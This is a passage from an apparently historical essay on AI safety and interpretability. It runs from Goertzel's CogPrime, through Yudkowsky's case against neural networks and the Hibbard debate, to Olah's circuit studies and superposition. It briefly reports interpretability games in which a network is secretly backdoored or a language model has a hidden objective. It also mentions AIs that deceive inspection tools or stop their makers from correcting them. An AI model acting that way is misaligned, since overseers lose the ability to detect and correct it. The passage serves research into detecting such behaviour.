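They also found it implausible that anyone could be highly certain how minds far more capable than their own would behave, though they said they would love to be proven wrong. This general doubt is less persuasive than the specific obstacles because, as with Deep Blue, a proof about an AGI's goals would not have to predict its every move.

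Goertzel and Pitt called the institute's work on Friendly AI admirable and kept much of it in their own proposal. They recommended giving an AGI one or more stable top goals and letting it derive subgoals from them. They argued for this by comparing such an AGI with people, whose motives the word "goal" describes only roughly. People drop goals, pursue conflicting ones and are often mistaken about which one they are pursuing. They may also abuse power when nobody oversees them, and it is hard to predict what much greater intelligence would do to their motives. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged the counter-argument that human brains are known to support at least moderately ethical behaviour, while the ethical tendencies of less brain-like machines are poorly understood.

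To keep the top goals stable, they suggested embedding each one in a network of related concepts, which might continue to influence the system in much the same way if the goal itself disappeared. This would protect a good goal from accident or sabotage, but it would also make a mistaken goal harder for a programmer to correct. By contrast, deleting "Patient survives" from the ambulance graph leaves that program with no goal.

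They also hoped that a community of AGIs would correct any member that went wrong, which would be easier if the AGIs could inspect each other's minds. Cyc was ideal for this purpose because it was a knowledge base written entirely in logic with a standard vocabulary, so every copy could follow the reasoning of every other. But most AGI researchers doubted that a fully explicit system could reach advanced AGI with a feasible amount of computing. OpenCog's mixed design was less readable. Each copy would learn concepts that might have no compact equivalent in shared words, which would make it hard for a person or another copy to read. Even two copies of OpenCog would therefore need a translation mechanism, which nobody had yet implemented.

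Goertzel was more optimistic in *CogPrime*. He claimed that an AGI with sensible ethical goals and rigorous reasoning about uncertainty should behave ethically much more reliably than any human. He also admitted that his arguments for most of the paper's claims were informal.

### What the programs did

By 2012 the OpenCog team had implemented only part of CogPrime. In 2007 and 2008 a variant called OpenPetBrain controlled dogs in a virtual world. The dogs learned new behaviours by imitation and reward, responded to commands and questions in English, and explored on their own. Goertzel conceded that their intelligence was not closely comparable to real dogs'. In 2009 and 2010 the team used OpenCog to control a Nao, a small humanoid robot, by attaching separate software for perception and movement in what he called an extremely simplistic way. The next project was a game world inspired by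 Minecraft, where a character was meant to watch another build steps to reach a high object and then apply the idea elsewhere.

Some components had uses that required neither the rest of the architecture nor an AGI with goals of its own. The reasoning component and language-processing software together generated biological hypotheses from research paper abstracts, and MOSES analysed biological and financial data. Goertzel had tested the goal system only in fairly simple cases in the virtual world.

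The team took the modest goals in those tests from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of motivation. They included maintaining energy, becoming more certain about the world and seeking the company of other agents. Goertzel and Pitt mainly wanted to learn how such demands interact, and had not chosen the goals to promote friendliness. The experiments are therefore evidence that explicit goals can help run a simple agent, but they do not show whether a goal as abstract as Friendliness would stay readable in a capable one.

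Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014) described the CogPrime architecture in more than 500 pages in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*. The project later moved to a successor framework, Hyperon. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), CogPrime still applies to the new software, although its name "never particularly caught on". The system still starts from given top-level goals, creates, merges and eliminates subgoals, and chooses actions that seem likely to achieve its goals in the current context. Hyperon also supports sets of rules that rewrite one another, so a rule that a person had read and understood might later take a different form. As of 2023, CogPrime in Hyperon was still a research programme, and according to the paper, hands-on work might change the design heavily.

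## The case against neural networks in early AI safety, 2006 to 2015

By June 2006 Yudkowsky had lost confidence in most of his 2001 design, *Creating Friendly AI*. *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard 2006), part of an email argument between him and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, quotes him as unable to think offhand of "any particular positive proposal" in the design that was correct, except perhaps for one standard result in probability theory. He thought some of its criticisms of other methods still held, since it is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right.

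The emails were about a chapter Yudkowsky (2006) was drafting for a book on global catastrophes. Oxford University Press published the chapter as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). It contains his main argument against building a safe AI out of neural networks.

### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky made the argument in pieces, spread over several sections of the chapter. Put together, they say roughly this:

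- People can rely on a machine only if they understand its design.
- Nobody understands how a neural network makes its decisions, and there is no easy way to find out.
- Testing can't make up for this, because a powerful AI will meet situations unlike any in the tests.
- People can't count on correcting the AI later, because one more intelligent than its makers could stop them.
- The AI will rewrite itself many times, and it must keep exactly the same goal each time.

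He concluded that the most powerful techniques of the day had "basic incompatibilities" with Friendly AI as he then saw it, so building it would require different techniques.

The claim about understanding rests partly on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It implies that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Chip designers can still make circuits that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand and never have to judge an arbitrary one. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will hold 30 tons, with a margin for error. But the theorem does not show that any particular network is impossible to understand. For example, a line of algebra explains the ambulance network, which a training program could have produced.

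Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks "cannot easily be rendered unopaque". He said this was because their developers had not been thinking about the long-term problems of Friendly AI. This might explain why few people had tried to make networks readable, but it is weak evidence that trying would fail. He cited no attempts, although Hinton and Elman had published theirs years earlier.

He wanted the goal preserved exactly because even a small risk of damage adds up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had a one in 1,000 chance of damaging the goal, the goal would survive 1,000 rewrites with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. To raise that to 99%, the designers would have to cut the risk per rewrite to about one in 100,000. These figures are invented, and they assume that the AI never notices and repairs the damage.

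Yudkowsky applied this standard to evolutionary programming, in which a computer generates programs by mutation and selection. He objected that the resulting code does what its makers ask most of the time, under the circumstances they tested, but may also do something else. The same objection applies to a trained network if nobody can tell what goal it has, because there is then no way to check that its next version has the same goal.

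How much a slight change in an AI's goal matters depends on how suddenly AI improves. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, the chain dies out after an average of about 1,700 improvements. If each leads to 1.0006, the expected number grows without limit. He thought a sharp jump was the most likely outcome, and he would not count on monitoring the AI against its will, which was the purpose of the 2001 flight recorder. But if people train each version themselves and have months to examine it before they train the next, they may be able to find and fix a slight change in its goal.

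Yudkowsky thought people could build powerful AI without understanding it, and that the better their hardware, the less they would need to understand. His extreme case was natural selection, which produced human intelligence with no understanding at all. One way he thought catastrophe could happen was that researchers would build an AI by accumulating algorithms that worked, without knowing how the combination worked. His nightmare scenario was that mature, publicly available techniques could produce an AI but not a Friendly one, leaving safety researchers to redo three decades of work.

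### The tank story

Yudkowsky used a story about the US Army to show why testing isn't enough. Researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then sorted the remaining 100 correctly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

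Classifying all 100 unseen photographs correctly rules out luck, since a coin toss would get them all right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But it doesn't show whether the network was detecting tanks or cloudy skies, because the two coincide in every picture. The ambulance network that used the time of day instead of the traffic had the same fault.

The story may not be true. Yudkowsky said in a footnote that he had found no first-hand report of it. He told it again in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), and in a response published with that paper, the philosopher Colin Allen recalled hearing it more than 25 years earlier. Allen added that if the moral was not to rely on backpropagation, it was hardly news. Even if someone made it up, the story illustrates how a network can pass a test for the wrong reason, but it is not evidence of how often this happens.

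### Hibbard's reply

Yudkowsky used the tank story to attack a proposal Hibbard published in 2001. Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it would, a superintelligence with that network as its goal might cover the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

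Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one specific algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns which actions bring it reward. Hibbard used the term for a problem that many algorithms might solve, including some that nobody had yet invented, so the failure of one crude network was little evidence against his proposal. He also thought the smiley example contradicted itself, because it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

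In the emails, Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would want. In his example, an AI trains on three pictures of human smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. It later encounters two new human smiles and three smileys. A rule that accepts only the human smiles fits the training pictures perfectly, and so does a rule that accepts all five. The AI may therefore be able to distinguish a smiley from a face and still classify both as good.

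An enormous number of rules can fit the same labelled examples. A black-and-white picture of nine pixels can take 512 forms, and there are 2⁵¹² ways to sort those forms into good and bad. Fifteen different labelled examples settle fifteen of the 512 labels and leave 2⁴⁹⁷ rules that fit equally well. A learning algorithm must favour some of these rules over others, and Yudkowsky argued that it need not favour the ones a person would.

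Hibbard replied that people agree on such classifications well enough to understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if rewarded for doing so. By 2004 he had given up on fixing the machine's recognition of happiness in advance, and proposed that it keep learning to recognize happiness instead. Yudkowsky answered that a machine rewarded for human agreement might prefer tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", the same trick as the virtual dog's recording of "good dog".

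Hibbard was right about reinforcement learning, and the tank story can't discredit methods that work differently. Yudkowsky said he did not think reinforcement learning was enough for intelligence, and Hibbard pointed out that it was then no threat either. But the ambiguity in the 15 pictures affects any system that learns from them, so a better algorithm does not remove it. More intelligence may help the machine work out what people meant without giving it the goal of doing what they meant.

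Yudkowsky traced the danger to people not understanding how the AI classifies its training examples. That is as much a reason to look inside neural networks as to avoid them. If the Army's researchers had been able to see that their network was measuring the brightness of the sky, they could have taken new photographs.

### Learning systems that people can read

In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", a blog post of 17 November 2008, Yudkowsky denied that rejecting neural networks ("connectionist" AI) left only symbolic logic. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* quotes a summary of the post that calls the two "just two different designs out of many possible ones." Yudkowsky mainly objected to the hype, complaining that people outside the field still took neural networks for a revolutionary new idea, though they had not produced real AI in some 30 years. He said he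 drew no particular conclusion from the 30 years themselves. He also thought that sharing one feature with the brain, its neurons, did not by itself make a program intelligent.

With Bostrom he went on to recommend other methods that learn from data. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose algorithm rejects black mortgage applicants, even though the bank has hidden every applicant's race from it. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. They thought an auditor would have a better chance with either of two other kinds of system:

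- A decision tree, which sorts each case by a series of questions
- A Bayesian network, a graph of variables with probabilities that state how each depends on others

In a decision tree, the auditor might find a question about whether the applicant was born in or had once lived in certain districts. The auditor would still need to know that those districts were poor and that black applicants were more likely to come from them, because the tree does not record this. A program can learn such a tree from past cases, so designers had another option besides writing goals by hand or training networks that nobody can read.

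The advantage shrinks as these systems grow. A tree with three yes-or-no questions in a row has eight possible endings, and one with 20 has more than a million. Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of Yudkowsky's renamed institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this difficulty in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* in August 2013. He noted that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily easier to understand than a large neural network. He also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the software people use to inspect it.

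Muehlhauser summarised what he called a common view, that logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones and that AI's most powerful methods tend to be among the least transparent. He acknowledged that a formal proof covers only the conditions someone thought to specify, and he quoted an estimate that even in one celebrated project, engineers had applied formal methods to only about a tenth of the system.

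Muehlhauser also reported work on making neural networks more transparent. Taylor (2005) suggested ways to extract understandable rules from a trained network so that safety engineers could analyse them formally. For instance, engineers might extract the rule "take the bridge if it is quicker" from the ambulance network and prove that the rule has certain properties. Such a proof applies to the network only to the extent that the rule matches it. Muehlhauser called these methods fairly primitive and not yet widely applicable, and referred readers to Nusser (2009) and to Pulina and Tacchella (2011) for more on them.

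In the same footnote he mentioned a technique from Andrew Ng (2011) for finding the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit. In the ambulance network, the unit h₁ adds 0.3 times the minutes by the bridge to 0.1 times the minutes by the ring road. For a fixed value of √(*b*² + *r*²), h₁ is highest when the bridge takes three times as long as the ring road, which suggests that it is mainly sensitive to delay on the bridge. The method does not identify the other inputs that the unit responds to.

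Ng applied the technique to a sparse autoencoder trained on images, to see which visual features it had learned. This was less ambitious than the later use of sparse autoencoders on language models, because Ng was studying the autoencoder itself. But in 2013 MIRI's website described a way of looking inside a sparse autoencoder. Muehlhauser even suggested investing disproportionately in both transparent methods and "techniques for increasing the transparency of typically opaque AI methods."

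### The strategy conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 five people met to discuss what MIRI should be doing:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, research fellow at MIRI
- Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director
- Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell
- Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford
- Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later the head of Anthropic

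MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the conversation before publishing it, so the wording is not always the speakers' own. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt had repeatedly found MIRI's strategy hard to believe in. He asked whether MIRI's technical work was likely to help and whether it was reaching the right people.

According to MIRI's transcript (2014), Muehlhauser thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", meaning a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. He contrasted it with autopilot software, whose designers choose an architecture that lets them guarantee limits on its behaviour, even though this takes much more design effort. He was therefore recommending the harder route, although he expected other people to take the easier one.

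Amodei questioned whether the easier route was so dangerous. He agreed that with the perceptual systems of the day "you can't understand internally exactly what the system is doing", but doubted that an AI using them would necessarily be unsafe. He thought an AI with such a module could probably understand it and its limitations. He asked at what level of processing a designer needed to start worrying about the system's overall goals. As a test case, he imagined that Google built a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex within 10 or 20 years, and asked whether Yudkowsky would put it in a Friendly AI.

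Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to use a learned module in an AI if people understood its learning algorithm, though apparently not everything it had learned, and if the module formed beliefs without making decisions. He was also fairly relaxed about programs that learned how to act, at the level of power they had then, provided they did not decide how the AI modified itself. He would worry much more about the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon.

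This objection was narrower than the one in his chapter, and it is hard to reconcile with the chapter's own examples. The tank classifier forms beliefs but makes no decisions, so this objection would not have kept it out of a Friendly AI. An AI that relied on such a classifier to recognise people could have a readable goal of protecting them and still protect the wrong things.

Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about making a finished system safe. He said that an AI that had evolved its policies by trial and error and used them to modify itself scared him, although people might get useful output from this "horrible construct" after 50 more years of research. He thought researchers might be able to reuse individual pieces of a big AI system, but probably couldn't fit a Friendly design onto the whole.

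Steinhardt saw a sliding scale rather than the barrier Yudkowsky saw, in which the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add it. Building safety in from the start would need the least technical work but far more persuasion, because AI developers would have to agree to do it. Interpreting networks after training belongs at the late end of this scale.

Steinhardt also asked Yudkowsky whether he trusted statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said he trusted them to mean exactly what they stated. If every draw from a barrel is independent and comes from the same distribution, then after 1,000 successful trials he would put the chance of failure on the next one below one in 1,000. This agrees with a standard formula for someone who starts with no view of the failure rate, which gives the probability of failure after *n* successes in a row as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or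 1 in 1,002 here. But a superintelligence acting in the world would face conditions different from those its makers tested, and he doubted that testing alone could give even a 90% assurance that it would behave well.

Muehlhauser's answer was less stark. He said that when engineers send a robot to Mars, they test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of the system, and add spare hardware. He said a safe AI would need all of this and much more. Steinhardt objected that a Mars rover operates in an unusually restricted environment.

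### Theory first

Yudkowsky told the meeting he had never had much hope of handing an AGI project, 30 years later, results that would make its AI safe. The builders would have to consider safety from the beginning, so they would need the theory before they started. In his 2008 post he had pointed out that researchers took 17 years to get from perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, to backpropagation. He took this as a reason to start on the theory of Friendliness at once, even if AI was 30 years away.

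MIRI put this programme into a technical agenda the following year. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that designers need not only a system that seems to work but also a formal understanding of why their confidence in it is justified. They divided this understanding into knowing exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and knowing why the actual system should solve it. Researchers could study the problem straight away, but knowledge about the actual system would have to wait until someone had a practical design.

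Soares and Fallenstein explained this by analogy with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that follows every line of play to its end and then works backward, assuming each side always picks its best move. No computer can search the full tree of moves, but a programmer who knows about the tree can say what a practical shortcut is supposed to approximate. Without that knowledge, it would be hard to justify trusting the shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence. Yudkowsky's 2001 formula had a similar role in his own design.

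They also had an example of a system surprising its makers that was better documented than the tank story. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this solution in a simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant.

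Colin Allen complained in 2012 that Yudkowsky gave would-be builders of Friendly AI no idea where to begin. Allen thought engineers always start from existing designs, which they modify and test. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda listed problems to begin on, but offered no existing design to modify. They accepted that application often comes before theory, but argued that some of the theory had to come first here because mistakes could kill people.

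The ontology identification problem, as Soares and Fallenstein called it, raises the same difficulty that had led Yudkowsky to reject neural networks. Suppose designers give an AI the goal of making diamond, and define diamond exactly by the arrangement of its atoms. The AI learns its own model of the world, which need not contain anything labelled "atom", and if the AI adopts quantum physics, the designers' picture of atoms may no longer fit. To apply the goal, even designers who had written it themselves would need a way to read the learned model and find what in it corresponds to an atom.

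## From visualised neurons to circuits, 2012 to 2021

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Programs in the contest sort photographs into a thousand categories. Neural networks soon became the standard method for image recognition. They learned to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, but not even the people who had trained them could explain how.

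The people who looked inside these networks mostly came from machine learning rather than from the circle around Yudkowsky. Chris Olah, who worked at Google and later at the AI company OpenAI, began studying them in about 2013. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes Olah's opinions after long discussions with him and includes comments Olah added. Olah recalled that in 2013 many people thought it impossible to really understand a vision network. His first three years or so included several dead ends, such as visualising very small networks. He said that aesthetics probably motivated him more than optimism. He also cared about safety, and in 2016 he wrote a paper on practical safety problems in machine learning with Amodei, Steinhardt and several others. Amodei and Steinhardt had both questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013.

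### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Andrew Ng's technique for finding the input that most strongly activates a unit, which MIRI's website had mentioned in a footnote, is one of a family of methods now called feature visualisation. These methods reverse the usual training procedure by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting an image. A program starts from random noise and measures the activation of one chosen unit, or neuron. It uses backpropagation to calculate which way to change each pixel to raise that activation, then changes every pixel a little in that direction. After many repetitions, the noise becomes a picture of something that strongly activates the neuron.

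An unrestricted search tends to produce speckle that means nothing to a person. *Learned Features* lists several remedies, including penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and shifting or rotating the image before each step. Speckle that depends on exact pixel positions no longer activates the neuron once the image moves, but a recognisable shape still does.

Olah and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that simple methods of this kind worked remarkably well on Google's image classifier GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Neurons in its early layers responded to edges, and those in later layers to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects, according to Google Research's post announcing the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017). The training labels covered only whole objects, so the network had formed these intermediate categories without anyone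 specifying them.

A picture of this kind does not show what the neuron is for. In 2018 the Google team addressed this in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which they presented as filling a gap in their earlier article. They could now see, for example, that the network had detected a floppy ear and that this raised the probability it gave to "Labrador retriever". But a floppy ear could raise that probability by many routes, and finding the route required reading the weights.

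### Circuits in InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay published in March 2020, made three claims about neural networks:

- Features: the basic units of a network are features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations, meaning weighted combinations of its neurons. Often a single neuron is enough.
- Circuits: weights connect features into circuits, small parts of the network that people can study and understand.
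- Universality: similar features and circuits form in different networks.

They called the claims speculative and compared them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles mostly about InceptionV1. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compared the network to a program whose variables have names like "is_curve" and "is_dog" but whose definitions are missing. To fill in the definitions, a researcher had to understand the neurons first and then the weights between them. His team used the visualisations as variable names because a picture was easier to remember than "4b:409".

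McDermott's warning about wishful mnemonics applies to these names too. A neuron labelled "curve detector" might actually be detecting clocks, which often contain curves. The team therefore tested one family of neurons much more thoroughly than the rest.

The family has ten neurons in an early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover nearly the full circle. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on one of them, neuron 379. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and images without a curve. He did this without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired for each image, and the groups separated cleanly by activation. The team also drew artificial curves, the best of which raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations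 above its average. When they rotated an image, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one in the family began to fire.

The result is less clear for weak activations. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of those images. Weighted by the strength of each firing, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images. They had some evidence for this, since Cammarata began to see afterimages after hundreds of curves, and a picture built from the neuron's own inputs revealed faint curves he had missed. The picture is slightly circular as evidence, because it uses the network to correct the person checking it. They also found that barely visible changes to a curve could sharply alter the activation.

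The weights provide separate evidence. A neuron in this layer receives input from a 5 × 5 grid of positions in the previous layer, which contains simpler curve detectors. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the curve passes through five of the 25 positions, and the weight at each of those five is +1 for a simple detector of the same orientation and −1 for one of the opposite orientation. A complete curve then scores 5, a line that touches it at one point scores 1, and a curve bending the other way scores −5, which the neuron replaces with zero. The real weights follow this pattern, but there are also many small weights that the team could not explain.

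The team then wrote a short Python program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, using only what they had learned about the algorithm. The resulting curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones, so the team had understood this one function of a trained network well enough to reproduce it by hand.

They could also predict the effect of an edit. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines the pathways into neurons that respond to both. When the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is close to what the supervisor could do by editing an arrow in the ambulance graph, although finding the right place to edit took far more work.

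A designer would probably have left some of the features out of a hand-written system. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons that respond when fine detail on one side of an area meets smooth texture on the other. They seem to help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. These neurons and curve detectors also turned up in several other vision networks, including AlexNet. But Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal, and it covered only a few simple features.

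### Neurons with several meanings

In a later layer, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. It receives positive input from wheel detectors at the bottom of its field of view and from window detectors at the top, so its weights roughly describe a car. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of having a comparable car neuron.

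Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which share no property that would explain the combination. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and attributed them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. Each arrow in the ambulance graph connects one named thing to another, so its number has one meaning. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight covers 25 possible connections between meanings. A weight of 0.8 might be there because wheels are evidence of cars, and its effect on whiskers might be an accident that other weights cancel out, but nobody can tell this from the number alone.

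By mid-2020 Olah's team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage of its early layers. He still told his audience that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network". He did not know how common polysemantic neurons were, or whether some features had been missed because each was spread thinly across many neurons. Studying individual neurons for longer would not have solved that problem, so researchers needed a different unit of analysis.

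Researchers later replaced the single neuron as their usual starting point with features found by sparse autoencoders. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) returned to InceptionV1 and applied this method to its later layers, where parallel branches of a layer appear to specialise in different kinds of feature. Earlier work had already used the method to extract readable features from the early layers.

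### The case for safety

In Hubinger's account, which Olah called "pretty accurate", the most important way this work might make advanced AI safer was through auditing. Developers would inspect what a system had learned before releasing it, and if it had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they would discard it and train another. Olah's team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Anthropic later played similar games with a language model that had a hidden objective.

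Hubinger limited the claim to systems that are not actively trying to deceive the tools, so it does not cover the systems Yudkowsky meant his flight recorder for.

People could also use inspection during training to reward a system for reaching an answer in the right way. But the system may learn to pass inspection without reasoning any better.

Olah's larger hope was to change machine learning itself. Researchers at the time mostly tried many techniques and kept whatever scored best. He wanted them to practise "deliberate design", using their understanding of why a network worked to improve it. He argued that someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, while someone who has seen an engineer analyse a bridge will notice when the analysis is missing. He had helped found a journal, *Distill*, to give researchers academic credit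 for explaining networks, and he hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists. His aim was close to that of the Friendly AI programme, which wanted machines whose makers understood them, but he expected to achieve it by studying trained networks.

In a comment on Hubinger's post, he wrote that "principled model design" was much less effective than ordinary machine learning combined with automated searches for better network layouts. His team had found a cluster of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curved surfaces in three dimensions, all formed in one place. Anyone who wanted the network to handle such surfaces better might add neurons there. While his team was thinking about this, someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

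Olah took some comfort from the gap, because it meant interpretability was not yet speeding up the development of more powerful AI. The gap also left companies with little commercial reason to adopt deliberate design. The shift he hoped for did not happen in the next few years. Laboratories improved their models largely by making them bigger, and *Distill* suspended publication in 2021.

The case for safety also went well beyond what the team had examined. InceptionV1 labels pictures, so its neurons could not show how a network represents a goal. Networks trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games do choose actions, but Olah mentioned in his 2020 talk that some of them seemed to have largely failed to form meaningful features.

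Hubinger also reported Olah's hope that networks would become easier to read as they approached human ability. Olah thought weaker networks relied on confused concepts because they lacked the capacity for the right ones, and he had found InceptionV1 clearer than AlexNet. He expected networks beyond human ability to use precise but increasingly alien concepts. Daniel Filan, a doctoral student working on network transparency, found the evidence weak, because a network may use familiar concepts and still store them in a way that people can't recover. He compared this with neuroscience, where researchers struggle to find ordinary human concepts in the brain's wiring.

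### Could anyone understand a whole network?

Filan nevertheless wanted to pursue the idea. In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020), he proposed that developers should be able to examine a finished system and determine, before using it, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. This would require "mechanistic" transparency, an understanding of the system's internal structure that covers untested inputs. Developers would also need to recognise beliefs and preferences in that structure, but Filan admitted that nobody had a satisfactory computational definition of belief.

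Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, doubted that this could work for powerful systems. He compared it to understanding a laptop, which he did not think he understood mechanistically despite years of training in computer science. Laptops are designed to be understood and there is excellent material for learning about them, but neural networks have neither advantage.

He also worried about cost, guessing in the same discussion that understanding one image classifier had taken about ten person-years. At $250,000 a year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the roughly $50 it then cost to train such a network. A network 1,000 times larger would take 1,000 times as much work to understand if the work grows in proportion to size, and a million times as much if it grows with the square of size. Shah's doubts about finding readable parts make the faster growth at least imaginable.

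Filan replied that only the developers have to understand the system, and no single one of them has to understand all of it. Laptop companies, for example, divide the work. He also expected planning to involve crisper mathematics than image recognition does, so an AI's planning might be easier to understand than its vision. He was trying to train networks that divided into modules people could study separately.

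Shah eventually dropped the laptop example, but the exchange led him to a more useful distinction. Developers might build small modules, understand each one, and assemble them into larger systems, which is how people came to understand laptops. Or they might train a large network all at once and then try to understand it, which is more like studying a laptop that fell out of the sky. He thought the assembled system would struggle to compete with the large network. Filan's replies are persuasive mainly about systems built in stages, which the leading laboratories were not building.

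Olah answered such doubts by pointing to his own experience. People told him that his methods would fail on language, planning or very large networks, and he thought the concern reasonable. But many of these people's predecessors had said the same about vision networks in 2013, and he warned against moving the goalposts. Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post after the Circuits work came out, did not expect the manual inspection of neurons and weights to scale. Researchers have since automated much of the search for features, so Shah's $2.5 million figure reflects the methods of 2020, but his question about the cost of understanding a complete system is still a good one.

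### A program without source code

The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" came out of the Circuits thread. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah chose it to distinguish his work from saliency methods, then the dominant approach to interpreting image classifiers. A saliency method highlights the pixels that mattered most to a decision. It might have shown the Army's researchers in the tank story that their network was using the sky, but not what it computed from the sky. By 2020, researchers also increasingly doubted whether such methods were reliable.

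The comparison with software is older than the phrase. Olah had likened neural networks to functional programs in 2015, and Hubinger's 2019 account describes "reverse compilation". A compiler translates programmers' code into machine instructions, usually discarding the names and comments that made the code readable. Someone with only the instructions can try to reconstruct readable code. Olah thought people could do this for a neural network, though the result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

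Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the post, asked how faithful the readable version would be. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, suggested that it should be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. This standard is demanding but perhaps not the right one for safety, because accuracy on ordinary photographs is weak evidence about behaviour in rare situations. The analogy also has a deeper problem, which is that a trained network, unlike most compiled programs, never had readable source code.

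Elhage and colleagues gave the field its first explicit definition in 2021, using the same comparison with source code. Several members of the team had by then moved to Anthropic, and the team was studying transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Other researchers had been examining language networks since at least 2016, often with similar methods, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the new name partly marked a separate community. Feature visualisation was harder to apply to language models, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly more like another word and still have text. To learn what a feature in a language model responds to, researchers usually collect real passages that activate it.

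## Recovering features with sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2024

In 2020, Olah and colleagues guessed that superposition caused the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. In 2022, a team at Anthropic that included Olah and Amodei tried to produce superposition deliberately, in a network so small that they knew in advance every feature it had to store.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

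Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the network a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. The network had to squeeze the list into a layer of only *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then rebuild it:

- *h* = *Wx*
- *x′* = max(0, *Wᵀh* + *b*)

Here *x* is the original list, *h* is the middle layer and *x′* is the rebuilt list. The weights *W* contain one direction for each feature. The network stores the list in *h* by multiplying each feature's direction by its value and adding the results. To rebuild a feature, it measures how far *h* extends along that feature's direction, adds the feature's bias, a fixed number from *b*, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Researchers call this last step a ReLU and write the whole model as *x′* = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*).

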